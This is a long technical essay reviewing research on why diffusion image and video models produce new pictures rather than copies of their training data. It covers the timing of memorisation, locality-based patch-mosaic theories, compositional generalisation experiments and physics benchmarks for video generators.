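Favero and colleagues explain the delay by splitting the exact score function into two parts. One part is what a network would learn from an endless supply of similar pictures. The other is a set of small local pulls, one around each of the N training examples, which they call "scorelets". A scorelet matters only for noisy versions of its own example, which make up 1/N of the training data. Training therefore pushes the network towards it with a strength proportional to 1/N, and learning it takes time proportional to N. The shared part matters for all the examples, so the time to learn it does not depend on N.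 The proof covers kernel regression, a simpler method than a full neural network, but the same proportionality appeared in their image models and in a text model trained on Wikipedia.

By the same reasoning, a picture that appears a thousand times in the training set should take about a thousandth as long to memorise as one that appears once. This fits the finding that models copy heavily duplicated images most often, but it does not explain why Imagen reproduced three unusual images that each appeared only once. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an isolated example is at risk because it has no close neighbours for the network to average it with. The title of a 2026 paper, *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, suggests instead that typical examples are more at risk. In that paper, too, the networks generalised first and copied later, and the phase in between was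 shorter for wider networks. The widest had memorised more than 95% of its data after 4,000 passes through it, while the narrowest had barely reached 10% after 100,000.

In another experiment, Favero and colleagues trained two models on non-overlapping sets of 2,048 celebrity photographs each, then had both generate faces from the same noise. Until the models began copying, they produced nearly identical faces. After that, each model's faces became more like its own training images. Before copying began, then, a generated face depended on the noise and on what photographs of celebrities have in common, and very little on which 2,048 photographs the model was trained on.

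Those early faces were not always coherent. Favero and colleagues trained models on strings from an artificial grammar with nested rules. A program can check every output against these rules. One such grammar took about 4,096 example strings to learn. A model trained on 16,384 strings produced mostly correct new ones before it started copying, while a model trained on 256 strings produced correct ones only when it was copying. Stopping training early guarantees new output, but the output is good only if the model had enough examples to learn from.

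### Steps too large for a sharp solution

The learning rate, η, sets how far each training step moves the weights, and a large one can prevent a network from settling on the exact score function. If the training error is shaped like a valley with curvature c, each step multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηc. With η = 0.1 and c = 5, the distance halves each time. With c = 30, the factor is −2, so each step crosses the valley and lands twice as far from the bottom. Training can settle only in valleys where c is at most 2/η.

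At low noise, the exact score function changes abruptly between training examples, and a network that reproduces it sits in a very narrow valley of the training loss. *Taking a Big Step* (Wu, Marion and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the noise is low enough, a learning rate above a threshold proportional to σ² keeps the network from settling arbitrarily close to the exact solution. The proof covers one-dimensional data and two-layer networks.

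They also tried ten training points in a plane. With a learning rate of 0.05, the model generated points close to the training data, and with a rate of 2, it generated points spread more like the distribution the ten came from. But large rates also drove the network towards a Gaussian cloud, which has the right centre and spread but none of the finer structure. They do not claim that a larger learning rate improves quality.

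### Slower along the surface, but not towards it

Blurring the exact score function could easily have produced only blurred pictures. Most arrangements of pixels look like static, and recognisable photographs occupy a thin region that mathematicians think of as a surface within the space of all images. A useful new picture has to lie on this surface, at a point with no training example.

Chen shows how smoothing can achieve this, using an example with the two training points in a plane, at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The line through them represents the surface. The best guess for the second coordinate is 0 wherever the sample is, so there is no steep step in that direction to smooth, and the sample moves towards the line as before. Along the line, smoothing replaces the step with a ramp, so the sample slows down and can stop between the two points.

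If the software instead follows the exact score function and stops before the noise is gone, each sample is a training point with some noise left in every direction, which for an image means a grainy copy.

Chen also trained networks on points spaced around a circle. The samples landed on nearly straight lines between neighbouring points, forming a polygon that came closer to the circle as the number of training points grew. With few points, many samples were new but lay off the circle. A similar problem limits what the theory can explain about photographs, because the pixel-by-pixel average of two cat pictures looks like a double exposure. For this mechanism to produce a believable third cat, the model would need training pictures that lie close together, or some further tendency that bends the path between them. Chen calls the setting vastly simplified, since the training points are mostly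 evenly spaced and the networks have only two or three layers.

### The noise levels at which copies form

The proofs about scorelets, learning rates and smoothing all concern low noise, where the exact score function is sharpest. Dodson and colleagues looked for the noise levels at which copying arises. They trained one model on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs and another on 1,000. The first model produced no copies in 256 test samples, while 92.2% of the second model's samples were copies. They then generated pictures by switching from one model to the other partway through the process.

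When the model trained on 1,000 photographs handled only noise levels from σ = 8.4 down to 0.14, and the other model handled the rest, 92.2% of the samples were still copies, but none were when the roles were reversed. Swapping the models above or below that range made almost no difference. At very low noise, even the model that copied did not behave like the exact solution.

This conflicts with the proofs less than it may seem to, because with 1,000 photographs the exact weights are already concentrated on a single picture at σ = 2.25, which lies inside the middle range. But it does mean that a theory about what happens as σ approaches zero could be correct and still not describe the stage at which a model settles on a training image. Dodson and colleagues also describe a continuing dispute over whether the randomness of training prevents an exact fit.

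### Marion and Wu's position

Marion and Wu, who also co-wrote the learning-rate proof, argue that theorists have largely explained why large diffusion models do not copy. The training time before copying begins is proportional to the size of the dataset, so developers of large models run out of training budget long before that point. Marion and Wu think researchers should now ask what a model learns before then, and how its outputs come to be both new and convincing.

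They support this with experiments on CIFAR-10. A suitable set-up was hard to find because small training sets led to copying but poor pictures, while large ones gave good pictures but no copying within a reasonable time. They settled on 2,048 to 16,384 photographs and networks with 3 million to 201 million weights, then varied one factor at a time.

| Change | When copying begins | Best fidelity before copying |
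|---|---|---|
| More training images | Later, in proportion | Better |
| Larger network | Sooner | Better |
| More images per training step | Sooner, in proportion | Worse |
| Higher learning rate | Later than a proportional speed-up would predict | Better |

The first two rows are hard to explain with any theory based only on the ratio of a network's capacity to the size of its training set. More data lowers this ratio and a larger network raises it, yet both improve the pictures. The learning-rate result also does not fit the existing proof well, because the proof describes where training can finally settle, while in the experiments the benefit appeared during training, before copying started.

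The distance between generated and real pictures shrank, grew and shrank again, whereas Marion and Wu had expected it to shrink until copying began and then grow. They call this a double descent, after a similar pattern in models that classify or predict. In the middle phase the training error was low, but the generated pictures as a group were far from real ones. Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain this, because the distance followed the same curve for training photographs as for unseen ones.

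They suspected that the network learns to remove heavy and light noise at different speeds, but found no meaningful pattern when they separated the errors by noise level. They also point out a double descent in Bonnaire and colleagues' results for faces, which Bonnaire and colleagues do not comment on. Nobody has explained it yet, but it may be peculiar to small datasets, since similar experiments on ImageNet did not show it.

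Favero and colleagues found a simpler pattern on CIFAR-10, where FID was lowest when copying began and rose afterwards. They compared outputs with the whole dataset, which is several times larger than the training subset, so a model that only repeated the subset scored worse because its outputs lacked variety. FID can therefore detect copying if the reference set is broad enough, although it could not distinguish copies from new pictures in Marion and Wu's experiments.

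Other theorists would dispute how much is settled. One group has proved how fast a model's output distribution should approach the true one as the training set grows. A collection of copies approaches it more slowly, so a model that achieves the faster rate must be doing more than copying. Marion and Wu reply that such proofs usually assume a network with almost minimal training error and limited capacity, whereas standard networks are large enough to copy. Defenders of the capacity account could cite Pai and colleagues, who fitted a formula to some combinations of model and dataset size and found that it also predicted copying and picture quality for others. But in that study, models just past the transition from copying produced blurred pictures, which is good evidence for Marion and Wu's main point that a model can stop copying well before it generalises.

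Marion and Wu's claim seems right for a typical item in a very large and varied training set. It is weaker for duplicated images, which production models copy. It also depends on a long extrapolation, because the largest set in Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments had 32,768 images and Wan's training set is tens of thousands of times larger. None of these experiments tested video, where Chen and colleagues found that models reproduced motion more often than appearance. The structural memorisation measured by Kaiser and Kollmann also shows that particular examples can still matter when a model does not copy them.

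The timing of copying also cannot explain which new picture a model will make from a given draw of noise. Marion and Wu kept the network design fixed in their experiments because different designs are hard to compare fairly. But the design may explain much of which picture the model makes, since many image networks work on small patches and process every position in the picture in the same way.

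## Predicting individual images from the training set

Many image networks are convolutional, meaning they pass the same small filters over every part of a picture. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, show that this design keeps a network from learning the exact score function, and they derive the function with the lowest error among those the design allows. The resulting formula computes a finished picture from a set of training pictures and a draw of noise. It needs no training, though one of its settings is measured from trained networks. On small pictures, its output is often close to what a trained network makes from the same noise, which is the strongest evidence so far that a new picture can be computed from the training data.

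### Locality and equivariance

A denoising network is local if its output at each pixel depends only on a small neighbourhood of that pixel in the noisy picture. It is equivariant if it applies the same rule at every pixel, so shifting the noisy picture three pixels left shifts the output three pixels left. Small filters make a network local, and reusing them across the picture makes it equivariant.

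The exact score function comes from a weighted average of whole training pictures, with a single set of weights for the entire image. Under locality, each pixel q has its own set:

m(q) = Σ wᵢ(q)·aᵢ(q)

wᵢ(q) = exp(−‖x[Ω] − aᵢ[Ω]‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x[Ω] − aⱼ[Ω]‖² / 2σ²)

Here aᵢ(q) is the value of training picture i at pixel q, and [Ω] means that only the neighbourhood around q counts towards the distance.

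Suppose there are two training pictures, A and B. The left half of the noisy picture has a squared distance of 1 from A and 3 from B, and the right half has a squared distance of 4 from A and 1 from B. The squared distance over the whole picture is therefore 5 from A and 4 from B, so at σ = 0.5 the exact score function gives B 7.4 times the weight of A everywhere, and the sample moves towards a copy of B. If each pixel's weights are instead computed only from its neighbourhood, A gets about 55 times the weight of B for a pixel whose neighbourhood is the left half, and B gets about 400 times the weight of A for one whose neighbourhood is the right half. The sample then moves towards a picture that is A on the left and B on the right, which is not in the training set.

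Kamb and Ganguli call this formula the local score machine. It matches each patch of the new picture only to training patches from the same position, so a patch in the top left corner always comes from the top left corner of some training picture.

Equivariance removes that restriction, because a network that applies the same rule everywhere has no information about where a pixel is. The sum then runs over patches from every position in every training picture, and the formula becomes the equivariant local score machine. Without locality, equivariance only amounts to adding every shifted version of every training picture to the training set, so the model can produce only shifted copies.

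Real networks usually fall in between. Most surround the picture with a border of zeros, which marks a pixel as near the edge if its neighbourhood includes part of the border. Kamb and Ganguli allow for this by matching edge patches only with edge patches, and corner patches only with patches from the same corner.

### From noise to a mosaic

At the start of generation, the neighbourhoods are large and the weights are spread over many patches, so the picture gets little more than a rough layout. As the noise falls, the neighbourhoods shrink and the weights concentrate on fewer patches. The feedback that makes the exact score function copy a training picture now operates separately in each part of the image, so distant parts can end up copying different training pictures.

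Kamb and Ganguli prove that if the process settles down, every pixel in the final image has exactly the value at the centre of the training patch closest to that pixel's surroundings. They call such an image a locally consistent patch mosaic. A mosaic combines pieces of different pictures without averaging them, whereas Chen's smoothed score function can blend two cats into a double exposure.

The number of possible mosaics is huge. If a picture has k places too far apart to affect one another, and any of P training patches can fill each place, there are P^k combinations. If ten training pictures each supply one patch per place, four places give 10⁴ = 10,000 pictures, only ten of which are the originals. Twenty places give 10²⁰.

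However, neighbouring patches overlap and have to agree. Kamb and Ganguli illustrate this with 3 × 3 pixel neighbourhoods and a training set of two pictures, one all black and one all white. Each generated pixel is black or white and must match most of the nine pixels in its neighbourhood, so a single black pixel on a white background is impossible.

The effect on the count is easier to see in one dimension, in a ring of pixels where each pixel must match the majority of itself and its two neighbours. A ring of six pixels has 2⁶ = 64 patterns without the rule and 20 with it: all black, all white, and 18 with a single block of two, three or four black pixels. In a ring of 30 pixels, the rule reduces about 1.07 billion patterns to about 1.86 million. The number of new pictures still grows exponentially under the rule, but each extra pixel multiplies it by roughly 1.6 instead of 2.

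### The test against trained networks

Kamb and Ganguli trained two convolutional networks on four collections of small pictures: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST), everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10), and celebrities' faces (CelebA). One network was a ResNet, a plain stack of eight layers in which a pixel can depend on at most the 17 × 17 pixels around it. The other was a U-Net, which shrinks the picture and enlarges it again, so a pixel can depend on the whole image. They gave the formula and the network the same 100 draws of noise and compared the finished pictures pixel by pixel.

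The score, r², is 1 if the predicted pixel values account for all the variation in the network's picture. The table gives the median r² for each network, next to the r² for the exact score function, which always predicts a copy of a training picture.

| Training pictures | ResNet: theory | ResNet: exact score function | U-Net: theory | U-Net: exact score function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
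| Clothing | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Faces | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

The equivariant formula gave the best match in every case except the U-Net trained on faces, where it scored 0.85 and the purely local formula scored 0.90. Eyes and mouths are in nearly the same place in all the CelebA photographs, and a U-Net can use the whole picture to determine a pixel's position. When Kamb and Ganguli removed the picture's border by joining each edge to the opposite one, the ResNet trained on digits produced something more like a texture, and the formula's score fell to 0.77.

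One part of the prediction, the size of the neighbourhoods, does come from trained networks. The theory does not specify it, so Kamb and Ganguli tried a range of sizes at each noise level and kept those that best matched the network. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) restates the formula and still requires the size to be specified. Fitting the sizes takes little information from the network, since a short list of them cannot contain the details of a hundred different pictures. The scores also depend on how many steps the software takes. The 0.95 for CIFAR-10 comes from running the network for 150 steps and the formula for 20. When both ran for 20 steps, the score was 0.90, and Kamb and Ganguli have no explanation for the difference.

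### Attention and extra limbs

Most current generators also use self-attention, which lets each position in a picture use information from every other position. This breaks the assumption of locality. Kamb and Ganguli still compared their formula with a publicly available self-attention U-Net trained on CIFAR-10, reusing the patch sizes they had measured on the ResNet. The median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the exact score function.

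The network's pictures fell into three groups. Some were incoherent and closely resembled the formula's mosaic. Others showed a recognisable object and looked little like the mosaic, although their pixel values were still somewhat correlated with it. Those in the largest group showed a coherent object that followed the mosaic's shapes and colours. Typically the network had separated a foreground object from the patchwork and smoothed the background. Attention seems to supply the coordination between distant parts that a mosaic lacks, but no formula yet predicts its effect on a given mosaic.

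Where that coordination is missing, the theory predicts a familiar mistake, objects with the wrong number of parts. The networks trained on clothing produced trousers with three legs, tops with three sleeves and shoes with two toes, and the formula produced the same errors from the same noise. In the late stages of generation, the neighbourhoods are less than about five pixels wide. A blurred shape that could become a trouser leg may then sharpen into one even if the picture already has two legs, because those legs lie outside its neighbourhood.

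Small neighbourhoods cannot fully explain the cameraman with two right arms in the wave video, because video models such as Wan let every position use information from the whole clip. We would also need to know why attention did not coordinate the arms.

### Where locality comes from

Small filters are probably not the only source of locality. In *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2024) compared four networks trained on CIFAR-10, including two transformers, which are built around attention rather than small filters. All four departed from the exact score function in similar ways at intermediate noise levels, between about σ = 0.3 and σ = 10.

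The team also measured how much each output pixel changed when they altered each input pixel. In the network they studied most closely, half of the total sensitivity lay within a 13 × 13 patch at σ = 30 and within a 3 × 3 patch at σ = 0.03. They suggest that networks learn to work locally because doing so gives nearly the right answer for most noisy training pictures. With very light noise, a small patch is enough to identify the picture it came from, and with very heavy noise, the best guess is close to the average of all training pictures, whichever part of the image the network uses.

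Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that the training data determine which pixels matter. They start from the Wiener filter, the best denoiser that computes each output pixel as a weighted sum of input pixels. It splits an image into independent patterns of variation, called principal components, and multiplies each one by λ²/(λ² + σ²), where λ² is that pattern's variance across the training set. Patterns that vary much more than the noise stay almost unchanged, while those that vary much less shrink towards zero.

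An example with two pixels shows how this produces locality. Suppose each has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, as it might be for neighbours. At σ = 1, the best linear estimate of one pixel gives a weight of 0.37 to its own noisy value and 0.28 to the other pixel's. If the correlation is only 0.1, as it might be for distant pixels, the weights are 0.50 and 0.03. If the noise is reduced to σ = 0.2, even a neighbour with correlation 0.9 gets a weight of only 0.13, while the pixel's own value gets 0.85. The filter therefore relies on nearby pixels and uses a smaller neighbourhood as the noise falls, although neither behaviour is built into its design.

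Lukoianov and colleagues found similar patterns of sensitivity in a U-Net, a transformer and the Wiener filter for CIFAR-10. In a network trained on centred faces, the patterns were spread out, varied across the image and followed the correlations between facial features such as the two eyes. They then added a faint letter W to every CIFAR-10 picture, always in the same place but in a random colour, and trained a new U-Net. At low noise, its sensitivity took the shape of the W, because all the pixels in the letter shared the same colour and each was therefore useful for estimating the others.

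This experiment is hard to reconcile with the view that convolution alone makes networks local, since the same design became non-local when the data changed. Lukoianov and colleagues used this result to compute the neighbourhoods from correlations in the training set, instead of measuring patch sizes on a trained network. They also found that adding equivariance did not improve the predictions.

Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, later rebuilt the same formulas in a common framework and tested them against a different network, one with attention. Their comparison of the rival formulas on CIFAR-10 gives much lower scores than Kamb and Ganguli reported. The table shows the average r² in each study.

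| Prediction | Lukoianov and colleagues | Niedoba and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score function | −0.55 | −0.14 |
| Kamb and Ganguli's formula | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Neighbourhoods from data correlations | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Best version fitted to a trained network | not tested | 0.76 |
| A second trained network | 0.85 | 0.93 |

Part of the discrepancy may come from the measure. Both later studies report negative values, so their r² falls when a prediction has the right pattern but the wrong brightness or contrast. Kamb and Ganguli call their scores correlations, which would ignore such differences. The networks also differed, although Lukoianov and colleagues removed self-attention from theirs to follow the original procedure. The figures of 0.94 to 0.96 are therefore best read as results for particular small networks, with patch sizes measured on those same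 networks.

The second trained network in the last row is the fairest standard for these theories. Two networks given the same noise make pictures far more alike than any formula's prediction is to either, so the networks share something the formulas don't describe. The best formula in the table also relies on more than the original training set. Niedoba and colleagues adjusted its neighbourhoods to match a trained network's outputs and added pictures generated by a diffusion model to its training data. They report that a substantial gap remains and that their predicted pictures still lack overall coherence.

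The Wiener filter can score highly even when its picture shows nothing recognisable. The Kempner Institute's *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models* explains that a linear model gives an explicit relationship between the starting noise and the final picture. The amount of each pattern in the picture depends on how well the noise happens to line up with it. If the noise lines up with "light above, dark below", the picture will probably have a light top and a dark bottom. Getting such large areas right is enough for a high r².

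Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, prove that the training pictures affect a linear model's outputs only through their average and the correlations between their pixels. They trained one linear model on faces and a second on the first model's outputs, and the two produced remarkably similar pictures from the same noise. Real faces and smears with the same average and correlations are interchangeable as training data for such a model, so it cannot explain how a network draws a convincing face.

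Levine and Weiss also tested the claim that the data matter most, by keeping the data fixed and changing the network. They trained several U-Nets on the same 1,000 celebrity photographs and generated faces from the same noise. The standard version, which shrinks the picture three times, made new and fairly realistic faces. A version that shrinks it four times, and so has larger neighbourhoods, mostly reproduced training photographs. A version that shrinks it only twice made badly distorted faces. Two other versions kept the standard neighbourhood size. One had fewer channels, which reduces how much information each layer can carry, and its faces were blurred. The other joined opposite edges of the picture, and it generated parts of faces without regard to where they belong.

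The data can't be the whole explanation for these results, since all five networks had the same data. Neighbourhood size alone can't explain them either, because three of the networks had the same maximum neighbourhood and made very different pictures. Levine and Weiss conclude that a model succeeds only when the tendencies of its design fit the data.

That conclusion is compatible with most of what Lukoianov and colleagues found. In the revised summary of their paper, they accept that architecture affects picture quality, but say its primary role is to capture the locality already present in the data. The W experiment shows that when a network's design lets it use any pixels, the data determine which ones it uses. It does not show that every design will use them equally well, and with only 1,000 training pictures, a small change in design was enough to make a network produce copies instead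 of new faces. Calling this role "primary" seems too strong for that case, but may be closer to the truth for large training sets, where very different networks make similar pictures from the same noise.

### What a text-to-video version would need

All these tests used pictures of at most 64 × 64 pixels, and Niedoba and colleagues note that the images in their own datasets generally show a single subject. Some of the networks took a category label, but none took a written prompt. A theory would need several additions to predict a clip like the Miami wave.

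To explain video models, the theory would need a formula for attention that covers time as well as space. The patches would be small blocks lasting several frames, so a clip might combine fragments of motion as well as appearance. Nobody has shown that trained video models do this. Models such as Wan remove noise from a compressed version of the clip, so the theory would also have to work on that version, where the size of a neighbourhood and the correlations between positions may differ from those of ordinary pixels.

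Captions are harder to handle than category labels. If there are only ten categories, a formula can take its patches from training pictures in the right category. But when captions are 300 words long, almost every training clip has its own description, so the same approach would leave only one clip to take patches from. The formula would then predict a copy of that clip for a training caption and make no prediction for a new prompt. A theory of text-to-video models has to specify which differences between captions the network ignores. It would also have to include guidance and post-training, which both pull the output away from the statistics of the training clips.

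The calculation would also have to take much less compute. For CIFAR-10, the equivariant formula compares each pixel's neighbourhood with about 51 million training patches at every step. Niedoba and colleagues did not run it on larger images, partly because of the compute required. A five-second Wan clip has 75,600 positions, so a billion clips of that length would contain about 76 trillion patches, and the formula would have to compare each position in the new clip with all of them.

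Even a theory with all these additions might describe the Miami clip only as fragments of water, rooftops and camera equipment. But the joke depends on a film crew standing over a miniature city, which is a combination of concepts rather than of image patches.

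## Combining ideas that never appeared together

Suppose someone asks an image model for an otter playing a cello on the Moon. The training set presumably contains many pictures of otters, cellos and lunar landscapes, but perhaps none with all three. The model has to combine them into one coherent scene, with the otter's paw around the bow and the same hard sunlight on the fur and the wood.

Compositional generalisation means correctly combining elements that a model learned separately and never saw together. For example, a model might be trained on some pairings of animals and settings, then tested on a new pairing whose animal and setting each appeared in training. Interpolation means producing a value between those seen in training, such as a circle with a radius of 12.5 pixels after training on 12 and 13. Extrapolation means producing a value beyond them, such as a radius of 25 after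 training on nothing larger than 20.

Producing a combination that is missing from the training data takes more than blending training examples. Let three digits stand for shape, colour and size, so that a large red circle is (0, 0, 0), and a 1 marks a change to triangle, blue or small. If training covers only (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the digits of any weighted average of these add up to at most 1, but those of a small blue triangle, (1, 1, 1), add up to 3. To draw one, a model has to learn each change separately and then make all three at once.

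Users of a commercial model cannot run this test properly, because they don't know which cells its training data filled. The Miami clip may combine less than it seems, because makers of monster films have wrecked miniature cities for decades, and behind-the-scenes footage shows their crews at work. Researchers who want to be sure that a combination is new therefore train small models on data they made themselves.

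### Circles and triangles

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) begin *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* by noting that Stable Diffusion 2.1 could draw lizards and goldfish in unusual colours but had trouble doing the same with pandas. It tended to tint the background or lighting instead. They suspected that its training data did not include pandas in different colours.

One study of such failures used simple pictures of a circle or triangle, red or blue, large or small, which gives eight classes. It trained a diffusion model on 5,000 pictures from four of these classes, which were large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles. Each picture was labelled with three digits instead of a caption. Three of the withheld classes differed from some training class in only one property, while small blue triangles differed from every training class in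 at least two.

By the fourth pass through the data, the model drew roughly the right shapes and sizes, but until about the tenth it strongly favoured red, the colour of three of the four training classes. It learned to use blue in the nearer withheld classes around the 20th pass and in small blue triangles around the 40th. The last step looked sudden, partly because a picture counted as correct only if its shape, size and colour were all right.

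The amount of data also mattered. When the team varied the number of large blue circles from 0 to 300, the model learned to change the colour once there were about ten. It learned to change the shape only after the number of large red triangles passed a threshold. The model needed more examples to produce the withheld combinations than to produce the training classes.

A poor choice of training classes could prevent the model from producing the right combination. With one set of classes, the model learned to associate smallness with triangles and drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Further training with an added class did not correct this, and sometimes made the model forget colours and shapes it had already learned. Okawa and colleagues found a similar order of learning in photographs of celebrities classed by gender, smile and hair colour, although the model learned one withheld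 combination before the training classes.

### Learning a grammar from examples

Real pictures have more structure than a grid of independent properties. Edges make up an eye, eyes and a mouth make up a face, and the face has to suit the body below it. *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained* (Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues, 2025) studies this layering with an artificial grammar. One symbol at the top expands into a short string of symbols, and each of those expands again, for L levels in total. Every symbol has m alternative expansions, called synonyms. The model is trained only on the bottom row, the finished sentence.

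Take a grammar with eight symbols at each level, four alternative expansions per symbol, two symbols in each expansion and four levels. Its sentences are 16 symbols long, and it allows 8 × 4¹⁵ of them, about 8.6 billion. According to the theory, the number of training sentences needed to learn the whole grammar grows as

P ~ v·m^(L+1)

where v is the number of symbols per level. Leaving constant factors aside, that is 8 × 4⁵, or about 8,200 sentences. A model could thus learn to write billions of correct sentences from a tiny fraction of them.

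Favero and colleagues drew the training sentences at random instead of holding back chosen combinations. They stopped training before the network could memorise the sentences, then checked how many of 1,024 generated sentences obeyed the rules at each level. Models trained on little data learned only which symbols could stand next to each other. With more data, they also obeyed the rules for longer stretches, and each further level took about m times as many sentences. Models learned the rules in the same order when they saw fresh sentences at every step, so longer training had a similar effect to a larger training set.

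The theory explains this order by the contexts in which symbols appear. "Sofa" and "couch" appear near the same words, so a network that tracks neighbouring words can group them together. It can then find patterns among these groups, combine them into higher-level groups, and repeat the process. Higher-level rules leave weaker statistical traces, so the network needs more examples to detect them.

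A language model trained on web pages showed the same progression. After a billion tokens, it wrote sentences such as "I sort came to smile around, because I was in China okay." After ten billion, its text stayed coherent for longer but still drifted. An image model first produced textures, then vague areas of colour, then parts that looked like objects, and finally coherent scenes.

These checks support the predicted order of learning, but they do not show that photographs follow a grammar of this kind. The artificial grammar is also unusually regular, since every sentence has the same branching structure and all expansions are equally likely. Because the withheld sentences were left out by chance, the experiment shows that a model can learn rules from a small sample, but not what happens when two particular elements never appear together in training, as in Okawa and colleagues' experiment.

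### Variety and range

A training set can grow by adding more pictures of the same combinations or by adding new combinations. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* They drew four shapes in eight colours and trained models on different shares of the 32 combinations, keeping the total number of pictures fixed. Accuracy on the withheld combinations rose as training included more combinations, even though each then had fewer pictures. Adding pictures without adding combinations did not consistently raise accuracy.

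In a larger set of experiments, the models' success depended on how many colours each shape had appeared in. With two colours per shape, the models got about 40% of the withheld combinations right. With four they got between 59% and 100%, and with six or more they got all of them. If large models behave the same way, a video model would learn more about film crews from a few clips shot in each of many places than from thousands shot in one studio.

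The models combined shape and number badly even when training covered 75% of the grid. They drew the right shape 10% of the time and the right number 46% of the time. In most of the failed pictures, objects touched and the scoring software counted them as one, so the models may have done somewhat better than these figures.

Sethi and colleagues also tested single properties inside and outside the range of the training data. The table shows the percentage of correct pictures.

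| Property | Values seen in training | New values within the range | Values outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 100 | 96.8 | 51.5 |
| Position | 100 | 97.4 | 29.7 |
| Rotation | 100 | 100 | 68.0 |
| Number of objects | 100 | not tested | 52.5 |

After training on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels, the models could draw a circle with a radius of 24 pixels but not one of 27. Raising the number of training pictures from 10,000 to 80,000 did not extend this range. Circles placed outside the area covered in training also tended to come out the wrong size, even when the requested size had been covered.

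The average for rotation does not show how much the models differed. The team trained ten models on the same arrows, changing only the random seed. All ten drew the training angles correctly. Outside that range, four drew arrows accurately at every angle, three were mediocre, and three failed badly at the farthest angle. The training set therefore did not determine how well a model could extrapolate in this experiment.

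### Video models and the laws of motion

Simulated physics is a demanding test of whether a model has learned a rule, because a law of motion also holds at speeds absent from the training clips. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video models on clips from a two-dimensional simulator in which simple objects moved and collided according to classical mechanics. The models predicted motion almost perfectly within the range of their training data, and they got better at handling new combinations of familiar elements as training was scaled up. They failed outside that range, and greater scale alone did not fix this.

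Kang and colleagues concluded that the models imitated the closest training case instead of applying a general law. When a test clip resembled different training clips in different ways, colour had the most influence on which one the model followed, even though Newton's laws don't depend on colour. Size had the next most influence, then speed, then shape.

The same test is hard to run on a released model. *PhysWeep* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that video generators imitate the nearest training case, and varies physical quantities in its prompts to them. With LTX-Video, 110 attempts at pendulums outside the chosen range produced only one clip that passed the study's screening. Sethi and colleagues' results with still images count against a strict version of the hypothesis. At every radius outside the training range except 1 pixel, their models came closer to the requested circle than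 a circle of the nearest training size would have. Networks can apparently go slightly beyond their nearest training examples before they fail.

Benchmarks for commercial models use real events instead. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 experiments from three angles, twice each. In one, a rubber duck interrupts a row of falling dominoes. A model receives the beginning of a video and has to continue it for five seconds. Software compares where, when and how much things move in the generated clip and the real recording. A score of 100% means the generated clip matches the recording as well as a second take does. The best model at the time scored 29.5%, and models that made more realistic-looking videos did no better on the physics.

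Some of that shortfall came from the test itself. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) found prompts that left out necessary information, such as how fast a ball was rolling, and recordings in which unrelated movement counted towards the score. It corrected problems affecting 57.6% of the samples. Among six newer models, Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third, and better prompts helped most of the others. The paper also found that Sora 2 did notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025, so a score for an online service may not stay valid for long.

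*Apple-π* (2026) uses 400 cases from classical mechanics, with masses, speeds and angles written on the first frame. The overall score, from 0 to 1, averages five tasks, which include copying those values and choosing the right formula. Only one task requires the model to generate the whole motion, and the table shows its score separately. The last two columns give the lowest score on any single type of law and the score on cases that apply several laws in sequence, such as an object that slides down a slope and then flies off the end.

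| Video model | Overall | Whole motion | Weakest single law | Several laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.473 | 0.315 | 0.450 | 0.389 |
| VBVR-Wan2.2 | 0.373 | 0.201 | 0.347 | 0.387 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.313 | 0.160 | 0.288 | 0.235 |
| Wan2.2 | 0.267 | 0.149 | 0.245 | 0.200 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 0.177 | 0.155 | 0.128 | 0.183 |

Chaining laws is a form of composition, because the speed at the bottom of the slope has to carry over into the flight. Three of the five models did worse on chained laws than on any single type of law. GPT Image 2, an image model that drew a few key moments instead of a clip, scored 0.704 overall but only 0.406 on the motion task. Reading the figures and choosing the formula were evidently easier than working out the movement.

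Individual clips show the same unevenness. In one generated video in *Principia* (2026), a solid cylinder correctly rolls faster than a hollow one, but in a test of momentum, two blocks implausibly travel the same distance. *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (2025) reports that generated objects fall too slowly and violate Galileo's principle that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate. But it also suggests that the models contain physical knowledge that the right intervention can bring out. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that video models capture regularities that correlate with physical laws, such as liquids flowing and objects falling, but do not enforce those laws.

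That seems a fair reading of the scores, but the scores cannot confirm Kang and colleagues' explanation. Kang and colleagues knew exactly which speeds were in their models' training data, whereas nobody outside ByteDance can say whether Seedance 2.0 fails on a collision because its training data contained nothing similar or because it learned the wrong regularity from many similar collisions.

### Is it all recombination?

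People who call generated work "all recombination" usually mean that a model only rearranges elements from its training data, by rules it did not invent, and so makes nothing really new. Whether this argument works depends on what counts as an element.

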